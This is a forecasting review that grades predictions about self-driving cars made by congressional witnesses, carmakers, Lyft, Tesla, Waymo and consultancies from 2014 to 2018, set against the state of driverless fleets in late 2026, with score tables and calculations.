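| Machines will do 42% of working hours | World Economic Forum | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2022 | Miss (0) | Too high |
| Machines will do more than half of current tasks | World Economic Forum | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too high |

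## Vehicles: what witnesses told Congress about self-driving cars

Forrester's and PwC's forecasts of when driverless cars would spread had differed by at least a decade. Members of Congress could ask the companies building the cars. On 14 February 2017, five witnesses appeared before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The subcommittee's chairman, Robert Latta of Ohio, wanted to know what testing remained and how long it would take.

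Volvo gave dates, and the ride-hailing company Lyft gave a goal for that year. General Motors and Toyota would not say when they would remove the driver. The fifth witness, Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, explained why nobody could yet tell how safe the cars were. Senators held similar hearings in March 2016 and June 2017.

Witnesses used the levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering or speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human within set limits, such as certain roads or good weather, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

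### Volvo's dates

In *Statement of Volvo Car Corporation* (2017), Anders Karrberg, the company's vice president for government affairs, called safety Volvo's founding principle. He told the subcommittee that the company's vision was that by 2020 nobody should die or be seriously injured in a new Volvo.

Volvo's record was already very good. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found no driver deaths in four-wheel-drive XC90s, Volvo's large SUV, of the 2011 model year. But zero deaths is a very hard target for a company that sold about 660,000 cars in 2020. If each car is driven 12,000 miles a year, together they cover about 8 billion miles, which would mean about nine deaths a year even at a tenth of the overall US death rate.

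Volvo conceded in 2019 that technology alone would not get it to zero, and it limited the top speed of its new cars to 180 km/h. In December 2024, six members of a family died near Bengaluru, India, when a truck overturned onto the XC90 they had bought a few months earlier. The prediction was wrong, although Volvo's cars remained among the safest on the road.

Karrberg's second date was 2021, when customers in selected cities in the United States, Europe and China would be able to get the first self-driving Volvo, a Level 4 XC90. He sensibly limited the prediction to unsupervised driving in normal traffic on designated commuter roads, a condition also included in *Redding*, the trade magazine summary from AutoInc. Volvo would accept product liability if the system failed, so it had a strong reason not to launch too early.

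Volvo never sold that car. In January 2022 it announced an unsupervised system for a later electric SUV, but it did not release the system, and in 2025 it stopped fitting the laser sensor the system relied on. The forecast was for just under five years, and nearly ten have passed since the hearing, so the delay factor is at least 2.

A third promise depended on the second. Volvo wanted to give its commuters back a week of "quality time" a year by 2025. The average American commute took about 26 minutes each way, or roughly 200 hours a year. Cars would have had to drive unsupervised for a fifth of that time to free up a 40-hour working week, and for most of it to free up a full week of 168 hours. Volvo's customers got none of this time back, because its driver assistance still requires them to watch the road.

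Volvo did better with a modest plan for the same year. Karrberg said the company would start testing with up to 100 ordinary customers on Swedish roads in 2017, at first under supervision. In December 2017 Volvo handed cars to two families near Gothenburg, with three more to follow. The prediction gets a partial grade because the test began on time but was much smaller than the subcommittee would have expected.

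### Lyft's pilot

Joseph Okpaku of Lyft told the subcommittee that the company aimed to run a pilot in a major city that year in which customers could ride in an autonomous vehicle. Lyft and nuTonomy, a local start-up, began carrying passengers in Boston's Seaport district in December 2017, with a safety driver at the wheel. Okpaku had not promised to remove the driver, so the pilot met the goal he described.

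It was also an easy prediction, because the deadline was ten months away and nuTonomy was already testing cars in Boston. Okpaku had larger hopes, for fewer cars and cities rebuilt around people, but gave no date for them more specific than "near term". Lyft sold its own self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021.

### GM and Toyota decline to name a date

Michael Ableson, GM's vice president for global strategy, had been a little more forthcoming the year before. Lowy (2016), in *Self-driving cars are 'absolutely not' ready for deployment*, reported in March 2016 that he thought the cars were only a few years from coming into use, although they might not be fully autonomous at first. He was right, as by the end of 2018 the public could hail a self-driving car with a safety driver in the suburbs of Phoenix, and from October 2020 they could hail one without a safety driver.

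In February 2017 Latta asked Ableson for GM's timeline. Ableson said that GM would test with drivers, then offer rides to the public with drivers still aboard, and remove the drivers only when it had enough data. When Representative Leonard Lance of New Jersey asked again, Ableson said that the date would depend on "how quickly the data can be gathered". Nine months later GM told investors that it planned a commercial service for 2019.

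GM's subsidiary Cruise opened a driverless service to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise halted its service nationwide. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

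Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, had warned the subcommittee about public reaction to this kind of accident. He said people forgive a human driver because they can imagine making the same mistake, but have almost no tolerance for a machine's mistakes. He doubted that the public would accept 34,999 deaths a year caused by machines instead of 35,000 caused by people. Cruise's closure partly supports his view, since the human driver had hit the woman first. But the California regulator also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so the crash alone may not have ended the service.

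Pratt gave no date for removing the driver from Toyota's cars, and by December 2026 Toyota still did not sell private buyers a car that could drive unsupervised. Neither company's position can be scored as right or wrong. A member of Congress planning for driverless cars learned more from the order of the steps described at the hearing than from any date given there.

Pratt also explained why the first driverless cars would be taxis. The equipment cost thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars, and a taxi could spread that cost over many more miles. If the equipment costs $50,000 and lasts five years, it adds 77 cents per mile to a private car driven 13,000 miles a year, but only 17 cents per mile to a taxi driven 60,000 miles a year. Ableson also said that GM would start with ride-sharing fleets, and Lowy reported that witnesses in 2016 expected most people's first self-driving ride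 to come through a ride-hailing service. They were right about this, and private cars, which Volvo had chosen, were the harder market.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra told the subcommittee that self-driving cars probably would not eliminate all crashes and might introduce new risks. She also said there was not yet any practical way to prove the cars were safe before consumers used them, and no agreement on how safe they needed to be. She disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles.

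Her point about proof came from a calculation that she had published with Susan Paddock, a RAND statistician. If a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is

P = e^(−rn)

American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe, its developers must drive so far without a death that a merely average fleet would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. This gives

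n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

In March 2016 Google had 56 test vehicles. Driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, they would have needed about 22 years to cover the required test distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 vehicles could cover it in six weeks, but with that many on the road, the cars would already be on sale or in service. She concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test".

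Kalra compared self-driving cars to teenage drivers, who need practice on real roads to become safe but put other people at risk while they practice. Early users would bear risks that would benefit later users. She also noted that inventors had patented airbags in the 1950s, but the government did not require them until the late 1990s. Early airbags were powerful enough to protect an unbelted man and could have killed someone her size.

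Pratt thought that developers needed billions of simulated miles and that regulators should accept these as equivalent to road miles if the simulations proved valid. Simulation did become a standard tool, but the most convincing evidence came from driving on real roads, as Kalra had expected, so her statement about proof was correct. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, could compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers in detail only after it had driven tens of millions of miles without anyone at the wheel. Cruise had driven about 2 million test miles in California before it first removed the driver, less than 1% of what Kalra's calculation required.

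### "Absolutely not ready"

The Senate Commerce Committee had heard a blunter warning eleven months earlier. According to its notice for that hearing, *Hands Off* (2016), senators asked witnesses for their views on removing "unnecessary hurdles" and their plans to win over consumers, which were questions suited to people who already had a product to promote.

In *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) wrote that self-driving systems were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment", and certainly not ready for humans to leave the driver's seat. Missy Cummings ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University and had advised carmakers and Google. She told senators that the cars struggled with standing water, drizzle and snow, and could not follow a police officer's gestures. She also said that hackers could mislead their satellite navigation, and that a $60 laser could make them detect objects that weren't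 there.

She complained that companies were substituting demonstrations for rigorous testing. She cited Google's publicity about 2 million accident-free miles, a distance New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. But Google's Urmson (2016) told the same committee, in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*, that the company's cars had driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode and had 17 minor crashes, most of which he blamed on other drivers.

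Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, described the benefits for safety and for people who are blind or elderly. He gave no launch date in his written statement. He wrote that Google would like to test in more cities and run pilot programmes "in the coming years", and that it would work with partners to introduce the technology if it developed as Google hoped.

Urmson and Cummings disagreed openly about California's newly drafted rules, which required a human in the driver's seat. Urmson was disappointed by the requirement, while Cummings supported it. California began to allow cars without a driver in April 2018 and issued its first permit for such tests that October. The draft rule therefore placed little burden on companies in 2016, when Google itself kept a test driver in every car.

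Cummings's statement about readiness is a hit. Several of her warnings also came true, but they earn no points because they had no dates. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and the city's fire department recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its way. She had also said that people would climb into the back seat while the car was on "autopilot", and police in California arrested a Tesla owner for doing this in 2021.

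It is harder to say when the cars became ready. In June 2025 Jeff Farrah, who speaks for the industry's trade association, told the House that autonomous vehicles had become "commonplace on America's roads and highways" (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2025). At the time, driverless taxis served only a handful of American metropolitan areas. Even so, nobody could credibly have made a similar claim in 2016.

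Representative Michael Burgess of Texas, an enthusiast for the technology, agreed with Cummings about the timing. At a hearing in November 2016, he said that truly self-driving cars would not arrive "in any great numbers anytime soon" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Disrupter Series*, 2017). That was correct for years afterwards, but he gave no date either.

### The carmakers' timeline

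Mitch Bainwol led the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, whose twelve members had built 80% of the cars on American roads. He gave senators the fullest timeline of any witness on 14 June 2017. The hearing had no sceptic like Cummings. The Register's *You're all too skeptical of super-duper self-driving cars, apparently* reported no "naysayers" in the room and said that all four witnesses endorsed legislation.

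In *Statement of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers*, Bainwol (2017) expected Level 3 features "perhaps within a year" and Level 4 cars, confined to mapped areas, around 2021. Bainwol thought consumers were unlikely to be able to buy a Level 5 car until around 2025 or later, and that such cars would probably not be a majority on the road for three more decades.

In person, he said that Level 4 would probably begin before 2021, according to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Paving the Way for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). He also went slightly further than his written testimony by extending the lower bound for 2025 to cover private sales of Level 4 cars.

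Level 3 came much later than he thought:

| Market | First Level 3 car | Available to customers | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Honda Legend (100 cars, for lease) | March 2021 | 3.7 |
| Germany | Mercedes S-Class and EQS | May 2022 | 4.9 |
| United States | Mercedes, in California and Nevada | Around the end of 2023 | About 6.5 |

China's government approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for trials by fleet operators. At first, among the cars that went on sale, Honda's system worked only in slow motorway traffic, and Mercedes's only up to about 40 miles an hour. In early 2026 Mercedes left its Level 3 system out of the updated S-Class.

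Bainwol was probably relying on Audi's plans. Senator John Thune, the committee's chairman, had ridden in a Level 3 Audi prototype the week before and told the hearing that the company planned to release such a car in 2018. Audi unveiled the car but never activated the feature and gave up on it in 2020, so the two predictions probably failed for much the same reason.

Other witnesses had already described problems with Level 3. Urmson cited a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in which people took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and retake control. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 1,600 feet in that time. Karrberg told the House that Volvo would skip Level 3 for this reason, and Kalra agreed that Level 3 might increase crashes. Colleen Sheehey-Church of Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported only Levels 4 and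 5, because a drunk driver cannot serve as a backup.

Bainwol's forecast for Level 4 was correct, and even the spoken version was correct by a margin of about three months. The lower bound for 2025 was also correct. Thune added that manufacturers were increasingly confident that technology for fully self-driving vehicles would be ready by 2021. That forecast was partly correct, because by then passengers could ride in a car without a driver in one part of Arizona, but they could not buy one anywhere.

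The forecast of three decades is based mostly on how quickly Americans replace their cars. There were over 260 million cars and light trucks on American roads, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new car had been Level 5 from the day of the hearing, replacing half the fleet would have taken about eight years. No Level 5 car was on sale by December 2026, so Level 5 cars cannot make up a majority of the fleet before about 2035.

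### What the witnesses wanted from Congress

Federal safety standards assumed a human driver and required equipment such as mirrors and brake pedals. NHTSA could exempt vehicles from these standards, but generally only 2,500 a year for each manufacturer. Most of the companies wanted that limit raised, and nearly all wanted to stop states from writing their own rules.

| Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|
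| Cummings (Duke), 2016 | NHTSA leadership on testing; published test data before any certification |
| Urmson (Google), 2016 | New federal power to approve cars that meet or exceed existing safety levels |
| Okpaku (Lyft), 2016 and 2017 | Restraint by regulators; more exemptions; updated federal standards |
| Ableson (GM), 2017 | Exemptions for developing highly automated vehicles |
| Karrberg (Volvo), 2017 | Pressure and incentives for states to follow federal policy; safety ratings that reward crash avoidance |
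| Pratt (Toyota), 2017 | One national framework; credit for simulated miles |
| Kalra (RAND), 2017 | Independently checked safety tests; adaptable rules; pilot studies and data sharing |
| Bainwol (carmakers), 2017 | More exemptions; updated standards; federal control of vehicle safety rules |

A company that wants a law changed quickly has a reason to say its product is nearly ready. Volvo and Bainwol fit this pattern, but GM and Toyota asked for much the same help without naming a date. Kalra and Cummings wanted more testing and oversight, which gave them a reason to stress how much remained unknown.

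The House passed a bill in September 2017 that would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Carmakers could argue that the lack of a new law caused the delays, and Audi did blame unsettled American law when it decided not to offer its Level 3 system in the United States. The argument is weaker for Volvo. Its XC90 would have had a steering wheel and pedals, so it needed no exemption for lacking them, and Volvo did not sell the car in Europe or China either.

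In February 2017 Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan asked all five witnesses whether raising the limit on exempted vehicles would help get self-driving cars on the road. Ableson, Karrberg and Okpaku said yes. Kalra said "maybe", arguing that there was no reason to think companies would reach the existing limit and that they had no way to show their cars were as safe as the law required. By the end of 2021 no company had come close to the existing limit.

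Dingell also asked whether new federal standards would probably arrive too late for the industry's announced launch dates. Four witnesses said yes, and Pratt hoped NHTSA might speed up. NHTSA issued its first major revision for cars without manual controls in March 2022, so the four were right.

### Did the cautious witnesses know more?

All four lower bounds from these hearings whose dates have passed were correct. The eleven dated claims that something would happen earned 4.5 of 11 possible points, or 41%. Either the people who gave lower bounds understood the technology better, or lower bounds are easier to get right.

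Bainwol's record supports the second explanation, because he made both kinds of claim on the same day with the same knowledge. His lower bound for private sales held, but his forecast for Level 3, made only a year ahead, was wrong by several years. GM's statements also support it. The company was cautious before Congress in February 2017 but gave investors a date that November, and it is very unlikely to have learned in those nine months that the remaining problems were easy.

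In an earlier paper, *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect*, Kalra (2015) expected some carmakers to have cars on the road by 2020 that could drive themselves at least some of the time. Honda's Level 3 car missed that date by about two months, though Cruise was testing cars with an empty driver's seat in December 2020. Kalra's forecast was far better than Volvo's, but despite her caution she made the common error of predicting too early, if only slightly.

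Cummings took little risk with her lower bound, because nobody at the 2016 hearing claimed that the cars were ready for widespread use. Her claim became more contentious a year later, when Rob Csongor of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that AI systems could already have perception and performance "far beyond humans". In March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

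A pessimist who bet against all eleven dated claims would have scored 59% and been wrong about Lyft's pilot and the start of Level 4 service. The witnesses who gave lower bounds did better, partly because they chose questions they were less likely to get wrong.

Most of the gap between 100% and 41% therefore probably comes from the different kinds of claims the witnesses made. But Kalra and Cummings did understand better how little the test miles proved. The best evidence is Kalra's doubt about exemptions, because three company witnesses disagreed with her at the time and the limit turned out not to matter.

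| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some carmakers will have cars on the road that drive themselves at least some of the time | Kalra | 2015 | Outside prediction | 2020 | Partial (0.5) | Slightly too early; delay factor about 1 |
| Self-driving cars are not ready for widespread deployment | Cummings | 2016 | Lower bound | 2016 | Hit (1) | None |
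| Self-driving cars will come into use in only a few years | Ableson (GM) | 2016 | Outside prediction | About 2020 | Hit (1) | None |
| Self-driving cars will not arrive in great numbers anytime soon | Rep. Burgess | 2016 | Lower bound | None | Cannot be scored | None so far |
| Nobody will die or suffer serious injury in a new Volvo | Karrberg (Volvo) | 2017 | Plan | 2020 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 2.5 |
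| Volvo will start testing with up to 100 customers in Sweden | Karrberg (Volvo) | 2017 | Plan | 2017 | Partial (0.5) | Too high |
| Customers in selected cities will be able to get a Level 4 XC90 | Karrberg (Volvo) | 2017 | Plan | 2021 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 2 |
| Volvo will give commuters back a week a year | Karrberg (Volvo) | 2017 | Plan | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 1.1 |
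| Lyft will run a self-driving pilot in a major city | Okpaku (Lyft) | 2017 | Plan | 2017 | Hit (1) | None |
| GM and Toyota will remove the driver once testing shows that it is safe | Ableson and Pratt | 2017 | Plan | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Self-driving cars probably will not eliminate all crashes | Kalra | 2017 | Lower bound | None | Cannot be scored | None so far |
| There is no practical way yet to prove safety before deployment | Kalra | 2017 | Lower bound | 2017 | Hit (1) | None |
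| New federal standards will probably come too late for announced launches | Ableson, Karrberg, Kalra and Okpaku | 2017 | Lower bound | 2021 | Hit (1) | None |
| Level 3 cars will be on sale within about a year | Bainwol | 2017 | Outside prediction | Mid-2018 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor 3.7 in Japan, about 6.5 in the US |
| Audi will release a Level 3 car | Audi, reported by Sen. Thune | 2017 | Plan | 2018 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 6 |
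| Level 4 cars will begin operating in limited areas | Bainwol | 2017 | Outside prediction | About 2021 | Hit (1) | None |
| Technology for fully self-driving vehicles will be ready | Carmakers, reported by Sen. Thune | 2017 | Outside prediction | 2021 | Partial (0.5) | Narrower in form |
| Consumers are unlikely to be able to buy Level 5 cars before about 2025 | Bainwol | 2017 | Lower bound | 2025 | Hit (1) | None |
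| Level 5 cars will probably not be a majority on the road for three decades | Bainwol | 2017 | Lower bound | 2047 | Not yet due; on track | None so far |

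## Vehicles: company launch dates and consultancy adoption curves

Companies gave customers and investors bolder dates for self-driving cars than most of their witnesses gave Congress. Consultancies forecast how quickly people would buy or ride in the cars. The two kinds of forecast reinforced each other, because analysts raised their estimates when companies announced plans, and journalists and politicians then cited both.

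### Ford's taxi without a steering wheel

In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a Level 4 car in commercial operation in 2021. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, carry ride-hailing passengers and be available "in high volumes". *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that private buyers would have to wait longer. The forecasting firm IHS Automotive noted that Ford, like Volvo, was skipping Level 3.

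Ford planned to expand its test fleet that year from about 10 cars to about 30, which it said would be the largest of any carmaker. Its announcement ended with the usual list of risks for investors, which included weak demand, vehicle defects, new regulations and cyberattacks, but not the risk that the software might not drive well enough in time.

In March 2018 Ford still promised on its website to launch the car in 2021, within "geo-fenced areas" (mapped zones with fixed boundaries). A year later Jim Hackett, then chief executive, admitted that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. Lyft customers in Miami could ride in self-driving Fords from December 2021, but the cars had ordinary controls and a safety driver. In October 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, which was developing its driving software, and wrote off $2.7 billion.

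Ford's plan is a miss, although its date for the technology was good. Waymo had been running a driverless taxi service in Arizona since October 2020, using cars that still had steering wheels. Taxis without steering wheels took until September 2025, when Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, opened a service with them to the public in Las Vegas.

### Lyft and the end of the private car

A month after Ford, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, went further. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, an essay that Gov1 reprinted, he predicted that "a fully autonomous fleet" would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. Lyft's presentation slides repeated both forecasts and added that electric autonomous cars would provide one billion rides a year by 2025.

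Zimmer argued that cost would end car ownership. He wrote that the average American spent $9,000 a year on a car, and that most city-dwellers would give theirs up once self-driving fleets could carry them for less. He also pointed to a fall in the share of 20- to 24-year-olds with a driving licence, from 92% in 1983 to 77% in 2014. That is about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate more than 70% would still have a licence in 2025. Nearly all of the predicted change therefore depended on cheap driverless rides.

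All three forecasts were wrong. By September 2021 self-driving cars provided a tiny share of Lyft's rides, and nearly all of those rides had safety drivers. Waymo, the largest American operator, gave 15 million driverless rides in 2025, which is 1.5% of the billion that Lyft had expected on its own platform. In every large American city except New York, most households still owned a car. In *Motoring down the AV superhighway*, published in February 2025, Lyft's new chief executive, Risher (2025), wrote that he could not walk two blocks in San Francisco without seeing a self-driving car, but that the industry was "at the beginning" of a revolution that would not happen overnight.

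Zimmer was right in a public dispute with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, over whether driverless rides would come from privately owned cars or professionally run fleets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016), Musk expected people to own self-driving cars and rent them out when not using them. Zimmer thought owners would not want strangers in their cars and that passengers would prefer a professionally run fleet. Ten years later, nearly all driverless rides came from such fleets.

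### Tesla's drive across the country

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had "Full Self-Driving Hardware" (Tesla, 2016). Musk told reporters that this meant Level 5, but added that validating the software and winning regulatory approval would take some time (Fehrenbacher, 2016). He planned a demonstration by the end of 2017 in which a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York, drop off its passenger and go to park (AutoTrader.ca, 2016). On the day of the announcement, the new cars could do less than older Teslas because Tesla had not yet restored some driver-assistance features on the new hardware.

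Tesla did not make the trip in 2017. Musk said in early 2018 that it could have, but only with software written specially for that route. Around the start of 2026, some Tesla owners reported crossing the country, including from the Los Angeles area to New York, without touching the steering wheel or pedals, though they still had to watch the road. If their drives count as the demonstration Musk described, the delay factor is about 8, the largest of any prediction here that has come true even loosely.

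The claim about hardware was wrong too. Tesla replaced the 2016 computer with a more powerful one, and in January 2025 Musk conceded that many owners would need another upgrade.

On 16 November 2016, four weeks after Tesla's announcement, the Senate subcommittee that funds the Department of Transportation held a hearing on self-driving vehicles. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, its senior Democrat, said in his opening remarks that Tesla had announced it would "potentially make a full autonomous vehicle starting next year" (Senate Appropriations Committee, *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution*, 2016). Musk had promised one demonstration drive by the end of 2017, which Reed described as the start of production.

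Reed mentioned Tesla's plan in a list of companies' activities, not as his own forecast. The list also included Uber's trial in Pittsburgh and a delivery by Otto, Uber's self-driving truck company. He then asked what policy should do for the more than 4 million Americans who drove for a living. But he had listed Tesla's plan alongside things that Uber and Otto had already done, just after saying that the technology was "at the brink of becoming commonplace".

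The subcommittee's chairman, Susan Collins of Maine, had said minutes earlier that fully self-driving cars were "still years away" from the general public. "Years" must mean at least two, and the public could not ride without a driver until almost four years later, so her lower bound was correct. Her prediction is more impressive than most correct ones because Tesla had just told customers the opposite.

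### Waymo's 82,000 cars

Waymo had the best technology but still overestimated how fast it would grow. In March 2018, Jaguar Land Rover and Waymo announced that up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars would join Waymo's service in the first two years of production, "serving a potential one million trips per day" (Jaguar Land Rover, 2018). The cars would enter the driverless fleet from 2020. Fortune (2018) reported that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, called the million trips theoretical. In May, Fiat Chrysler's American arm agreed to supply Waymo with up to 62,000 more minivans. It had delivered 600 by then (FCA US, 2018).

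To make a million trips a day, 20,000 cars would each have to make 50, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time to charge. Waymo's cars make about half as many. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. At that rate of about 24 rides per car per day, 20,000 cars would make fewer than half a million trips a day.

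Waymo's fleet never came close to 20,000 cars. Eight years after the announcement, Bloomberg's estimates for all of Waymo's cities add up to about 3,700. The wording "up to" means neither company was strictly wrong, but a reader in 2018 would have expected a fleet in the tens of thousands by the early 2020s. The minivan deal had no end date, so it cannot be scored. Waymo retired its minivans in 2023.

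Both announcements also included a promise that Waymo would open its service to the public in 2018. It did so that December in the suburbs of Phoenix, but only for a few hundred existing testers and with safety drivers, so the prediction is graded partial.

### What drove each adoption curve

The consultancies and research firms, which had no launch to prepare, chose a starting date, assumed that some obstacle would disappear, and estimated how quickly people would then switch.

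| Forecaster | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IHS Automotive, January 2014 | 230,000 self-driving cars sold worldwide in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035 | The equipment adds $7,000–10,000 to a car's price in 2025 and about $3,000 in 2035 |
| Boston Consulting Group (BCG), 2015 | About 13% of new cars partly or fully autonomous in 2025, and 25% in 2035 | Costs fall to what buyers say they would pay |
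| McKinsey, January 2016 | Up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 fully autonomous | Engineers and regulators have solved the remaining problems |
| BCG, April 2017 | A quarter of US miles in shared self-driving electric cars by 2030 | Sharing makes travel in large cities much cheaper |
| RethinkX, May 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles in fleets of self-driving electric cars by 2030 | Regulators approve the cars around 2021, and a ride costs a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as a new car |
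| Strategy Analytics for Intel, June 2017 | A "passenger economy" of $800 billion in 2035 and $7 trillion in 2050 | People and businesses buy rides and deliveries instead of vehicles |

In *Automotive revolution – perspective towards 2030*, McKinsey predicted that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous "once technological and regulatory issues have been resolved". That condition makes the forecast hard to refute and not much use to a legislator, who mainly wanted to know when those issues would be resolved. McKinsey also predicted that fully autonomous cars were unlikely to be commercially available before 2020, which was correct.

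In June 2016, IHS raised its forecast for self-driving cars to nearly 600,000 sales in 2025 and 21 million in 2035. It said this was partly because of new research and investment by carmakers and technology companies. That was a reasonable basis for an update, but spending reflects what companies hope for, and the revision made the 2025 forecast less accurate. Worldwide sales that year of cars that could drive themselves without supervision were probably in the low tens of thousands at most, even including taxis and every Level 3 car.

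BCG's 2015 forecast that 13% of new cars would be autonomous by 2025 did better because nearly all of that 13% was partial autonomy. By 2025 far more than 13% of new cars could steer and control their speed on a motorway, although the driver had to keep watching. But BCG expected about 0.5% of new cars to be fully autonomous, which would have been over 400,000 cars, so the forecast gets a partial grade.

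*Is Car Ownership Coming to an End?* (Brazeal, 2017) summarises a Wall Street Journal essay that appears to include BCG's later forecast, of a quarter of American miles. The essay treated carmakers' moves and consultants' predictions as two signs that the age of the private car was ending, but the IHS revision shows that the two were not independent.

RethinkX, a think tank founded by James Arbib and Tony Seba, made the most extreme forecast. It argued that a shared car would be used for much more of the day than a private one and would last 500,000 miles or more, so the cost per mile would fall sharply and families would switch to save thousands of dollars a year. Its report, *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030*, says fleets "will" provide 95% of passenger miles. Seba and Arbib were more cautious when writing for newspaper readers. Planetizen's *Report Predicts the End of Individual Car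 Ownership* (2017) quotes them as writing that the disruption "could end" more than a century of individual ownership.

Brockman cited the Intel study to support his June 2018 remark to the House about adding trillions of dollars to US GDP. The study's $7 trillion was worldwide revenue in 2050, and not all of it would add to GDP, because much of it would replace money that people already spend on cars, fuel and taxis. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Representative Lipinski listed "autonomous vehicle technologies" at the same hearing, along with Siri and Google Translate, as examples of AI behind products that Americans already used widely. He may have meant driver assistance, since very few Americans had ridden in a self-driving car.

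### Driverless vehicles in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 American cities with Waymo service at the end of October 2026, with 15 more listed as next. In February, Waymo operated in six metropolitan areas, gave over 400,000 rides a week, and said new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. That plan was also running late, though by much less than the plans of 2018.

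The growth is recent. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa only on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within about a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Fraga puts its total distance above 300 million miles (*Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026). That is more than the 275 million miles in Kalra's calculation, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

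| | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 3,700 driverless taxis; 15 US cities | September and October 2026 |
| Baidu (China) | 3.1 million driverless rides in three months, or about 240,000 a week | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Pony.ai and WeRide (China) | Roughly 1,000 taxis each | Around the end of 2025 |
| Tesla | A small driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas | Early 2026 |
| Private cars | No Level 4 car on sale from any large carmaker | Late 2026 |
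| Lorries | Small driverless fleets, mostly in Texas | 2025 and 2026 |

The Chinese fleets have almost certainly grown since those figures. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started removing the employees in January 2026. Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, told senators in February 2026 that the company restricted its Level 4 vehicles to set operating conditions and that its customers' cars were at Level 2 (Eno Center for Transportation, *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*).

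Driverless lorries entered service later than driverless taxis. Otto's delivery, which Reed mentioned in 2016, had a professional driver aboard. Aurora, an American company, started regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the lorry maker's request.

### RethinkX's curve against the miles driven

No source gives Waymo's national total for the autumn of 2026, but it is possible to estimate one. California had 357,000 rides a week in September and about 57% of the fleet. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave roughly 600,000 rides a week nationally. A California ride averaged 4.25 miles. Americans drive cars and light trucks about 2.9 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is

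(600,000 × 52 × 4.25) / 2.9 trillion ≈ 0.000046

or about 0.005%, one mile in every 22,000. This assumes that a Waymo carries as many people per trip as an ordinary car. The title of Herger's post suggests a higher figure of 4 million trips a month, which would raise the share to about 0.007%. Adding Tesla and Zoox would change little.

New products usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The standard formula for the share s in year t is

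s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the share reaches half and k sets the speed. A curve that passes through 1% in 2021, when RethinkX expected approval, and 95% in 2030 has k = 0.84 and m = 2026.5. On that curve, self-driving fleets would have about 40% of passenger miles in 2026. The actual share is several thousand times smaller.

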